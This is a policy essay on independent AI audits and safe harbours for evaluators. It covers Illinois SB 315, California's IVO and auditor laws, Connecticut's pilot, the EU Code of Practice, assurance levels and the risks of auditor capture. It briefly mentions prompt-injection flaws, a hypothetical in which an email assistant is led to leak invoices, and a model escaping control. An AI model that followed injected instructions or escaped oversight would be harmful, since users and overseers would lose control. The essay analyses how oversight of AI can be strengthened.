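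In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to give good-faith researchers legal and technical safe harbours. Hundreds of people signed their open letter. The legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and the technical one would stop companies from suspending their accounts for the research. Neither would provide money or deeper access, but both would require little from companies, and the research can be valuable. For example, independent researchers found the prompt-injection flaws in Perplexity's Comet.

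In a letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for similar protection for embedded evaluators, including against retaliatory lawsuits, and for limits on their non-disclosure agreements. These evaluators face an added risk because a company could accuse them of breaking contracts they have signed. The forum also says embedding shouldn't replace broader access for independent researchers.

The difficult part of any safe harbour is deciding who acted in good faith. If a researcher got Porter, the imaginary email assistant, to leak invoices from a test account and then published the method, Porter's maker might call that a public service or an attack. If the safe harbour were only a voluntary promise by the maker, its own lawyers would probably decide which it was.

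## What the law requires of outside audits

Illinois has passed the only American law that requires AI developers to hire an outside auditor, and the first audits aren't due until 2028. The auditors will check whether a lab followed its own safety rules, but they won't have to test its models. The EU's code of practice does ask for outside tests. Most of the other American measures set rules for auditors but don't require developers to hire them.

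The table shows the main rules as of October 2026, when Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American laws and bills on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

| Rule | Who gets checked | By whom | What the check covers | When | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | The model's weapons, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks | Already applies | Possible fines under the AI Act |
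| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to be | IVOs designated by the state | Risks of an AI system or model | State sets criteria by 2028 | The IVO can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Registered auditors | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | From 2029 | The auditor can lose its registration |
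| Connecticut HB 5222 | Companies that volunteer | Up to five approved IVOs | Risks the state chooses | Pilot, passed May 2026 | The company gets no "evidentiary support" in civil cases |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Very large frontier developers | IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department | Whether developers are limiting catastrophic risks | Twice a year, if it passes | Not yet law |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed | An outside auditor | Safety controls | Signed September 2026 | No legal penalty |

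### Europe asks for tests

Companies can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they have to obey the Act whether or not they sign. Appendix 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves.

A company can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it compared Opus 5 with Fable 5. The other exception applies when a company searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and can't find any. It then has to allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

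Some exception of this kind is necessary because so few evaluators are available. But a lab might also get no applicants because it offered too little time or money, so the AI Office should look at the terms of the offer as well as the length of the search.

### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that, unlike SB 315, the frontier AI laws of California and New York don't require an audit.

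Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they test for dangerous capabilities, limit the risks, protect unreleased model weights and manage their internal use of models. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve weapons, certain acts by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

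Each year, an outside auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with these requirements and assess its internal controls. Suppose the lab behind Porter's model promises in its framework to run a biology test before every release and to call in outside specialists if the model scores above 50%. The model scores 45%, so the lab doesn't call them in. An auditor can confirm from the records that the lab kept its promise. But if the lab's testers forgot to give the model a tool it needed, it might have scored 60% with the tool, and the auditor could miss this without breaking any rule.

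The law requires the framework to explain how the lab uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but sets no minimum amount of outside testing. A lab could be fined for breaking its own framework if it promised evaluators 20 days with each model and gave them four, but probably not if it had only promised to consult outsiders "where appropriate". Lawyers may therefore advise labs to make vaguer promises, although a vague framework would look bad to the public.

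The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab publishes. The lab can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab has to publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the copy, but has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The state's right to see the report is subject to the same redactions, so officials may be unable to check an auditor's reasoning, just as readers couldn't check the reasoning in METR's November report on Anthropic.

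The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include outside auditors, so an engineer who tells an auditor that a monitor was off for two weeks may have less protection than one who tells the Attorney General, a difference some staff will probably notice after the dismissals at OpenAI.

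The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A bad audit would probably hurt a lab more by damaging its reputation than the fine would. It would also give the Attorney General evidence, but the audit rule doesn't stop the lab from releasing the model.

### Designated auditors without clients

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and stay independent of the companies it assesses. The law expressly doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system,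 an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

An earlier version of the law, described in a California Assembly analysis, would have counted an assessment against "an advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. The final version covers only audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it the first AI safety law of its kind in the country, although Connecticut had passed its IVO pilot in May.

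From 2029, the companion law, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered people from offering or conducting covered audits. Registered auditors can't take an audit if they have a financial, business or other relationship likely to impair their judgement, and can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Most commercial red teaming probably falls outside the law. A vendor that attacks Porter with hidden instructions, for example, is testing a product rather than checking the controls its maker needs to comply with state law. Licensed accountants are conditionally exempt from some of the requirements, so legislators evidently expect them to do some of the audits.

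The wording of such rules could affect whether Accenture may audit Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business group. Illinois forbids a lab to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest" in the other, and a lawyer could argue that a joint business group isn't one. California's rule explicitly includes business relationships, so Accenture would have more trouble satisfying it.

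Illinois also requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, but Kalkar and colleagues found that its law names no authority to designate auditors. Designation by California would be useful evidence of competence. But California's criteria are due the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so labs may choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection will oversee the state's pilot. A company whose AI system passes can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. This encourages companies to volunteer, but also to seek out the most lenient of the five verifiers. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. Ohio legislators have proposed a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

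The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would go much further by requiring an assessment every six months. Under a separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, CAISI would license the IVOs. The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and override some state laws. CAISI has since changed its name and lost its freedom to publish, so its licences might not reassure anyone who doubts the White House's neutrality. Illinois will let developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

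### How much an auditor has to take on trust

Two auditors can both report that a lab complied, even if one only read a policy and the other checked the servers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, the auditor mainly examines a particular system. The auditor might test Porter's model but take the lab's word that the product runs the same version. AAL-2 requires more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company. The auditor could read the lab's monitoring code, inspect its alerts and interview the engineers, but would still be trusting the lab to hand over all the alerts.

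Auditors at AAL-3 would rely on fewer of these assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. At AAL-4, they could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. A simple calculation shows part of the difficulty. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips, each doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. The time it needs to train a model at the Illinois threshold is

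$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{5}\times 4\times10^{14}}=2.5\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 29 days. To rule out a secret model of that size, an auditor would have to account for most of what those chips did all year, without relying on the lab's records. Looking at every model the lab admits to having wouldn't be enough. The auditor would also see a great deal of commercially sensitive work along the way.

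Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and labs to fund research into methods that would make such audits practical. For example, an AI could summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive for the auditor to read. But the auditor would then have to trust the AI, and the Hugging Face investigation showed how unreliable AI analysis can be.

The Illinois law doesn't specify an assurance level. Its audits cover internal controls and confidential documents, which is broader than testing a single model, but an auditor could satisfy the law and still take much of the lab's evidence on trust. If audit reports stated their assurance level, readers could at least tell how much the auditor had verified.

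### Which work the rules would pay for

Of the rules already in force, only the EU's code creates much direct demand for capability evaluation. The Illinois law will mainly create work for people who can read policies, trace decisions and interview managers. Some of them will need to understand frontier models, because the law requires auditors to have experience of employing or hiring experts in those models. But a large accounting firm could bring in two or three specialists and use its ordinary staff for the rest.

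The FRONTIER AI Act could create more demand for testing, since it would be hard to verify that a lab has reduced the danger of cyberattacks without attempting some. The amount of added testing would depend on the standards, which CAISI would help write. California's designation might help an evaluator such as Irregular attract clients, but doesn't guarantee that it will get any.

No American law passed so far requires anyone to examine a model's internal activity. This is reasonable for now, because interpretability tests have no agreed pass mark, and a test required by law today would probably be meaningless. Governments could instead require labs to allow on-site white-box research, which would help develop the methods before compliance depended on them.

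Connecticut's pilot is the most promising for deployed products because it covers AI systems, not just frontier models. If the state chose discrimination as one of the risks the pilot addresses, a bank could have its hiring tool verified and use the result in court. The Illinois law doesn't cover that tool, even if it rejects qualified women.

### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for a mandate is that evaluators who depend on voluntary access have to stay on good terms with the labs. Much of the public seems to favour a mandate. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed. The question mentioned a drawback, whereas people often support safety rules in polls without having to weigh any.

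Supporters also compare AI audits to financial ones. At a hearing on AB 1405 reported by Citizen Portal, the head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said businesses couldn't function without audited accounts. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce said the bill was premature because AI auditing has no objective standards. She feared that a registry would lead to inconsistent audits and make people trust audits less.

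Bennett is right that the comparison with accounting is weak. Financial auditors can check a company's profit against long-established rules, but there are no agreed rules for deciding when a model is safe. The lack of such rules is a much better argument against certifying models as safe than against checking whether a lab kept its promises, because an auditor can find out that a lab skipped a test without judging whether the model is safe.

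#### Too few auditors

The severity of the shortage depends on what the audits include. Suppose eight companies each needed an annual audit that took six people 11 weeks. That would be 528 person-weeks, or about 12 people working 46 weeks a year. Twice-yearly federal assessments would need about 23 people, which the field could probably supply. But if a full review of a company's models, security and management took ten times as much work, the federal scheme would need about 230 people, which would strain the field badly.

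The need for independent auditors makes the shortage worse because, as Kalkar and colleagues observe, many qualified evaluators work for frontier labs or their contractors. They cite other researchers' warning that auditors and labs who share friends and ideas about risk could form a "monoculture". Recruiting people from medicine, banking or employment law would help with audits of deployed products, but wouldn't add many people who can judge a sabotage test. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing auditors' skills independently, including whether they recognise when the evidence doesn't support a conclusion.

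#### Box-ticking and capture

A legal duty to hire an auditor creates demand for the quickest acceptable audit. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, and want auditors to choose their own tests and criteria instead of just confirming the company's. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialities, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". This overseer would be modelled on the American board that has supervised the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

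Illinois has nothing like this. A lab there must have an auditor, but it can replace one who wrote a harsh report. The law may therefore protect auditing as a business but do little to protect the individual auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms.

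Kalkar and colleagues would also have outsiders settle disputes over access. An oversight body would judge whether the auditor's requests were proportionate, and a separate arbitrator would make a binding decision if the lab still objected. If important evidence remained missing, the auditor could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion. This last idea would cost little and could work under the existing Illinois law. It would stop a lab from getting a clean report by withholding unfavorable evidence.

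#### Smaller developers

The Illinois law's revenue threshold exempts small companies from the audit, so the cost to them is a weak objection to the law, but the threshold may exempt too much. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors but few sales could train an extremely capable model without having to hire an auditor or publish a framework. A threshold based on spending as well as revenue would cover such a lab.

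Small companies could still face costs under the voluntary schemes. If banks or insurers began to insist on verification, Porter's maker might have to pay for it to keep its customers. California asks its agency to reduce duplication by accepting audits done for similar purposes, which should help keep costs down. Small audit firms will also have to pay California's annual registration fee, and a flat fee would take a far larger share of a two-person specialist's revenue than of a large accounting firm's.
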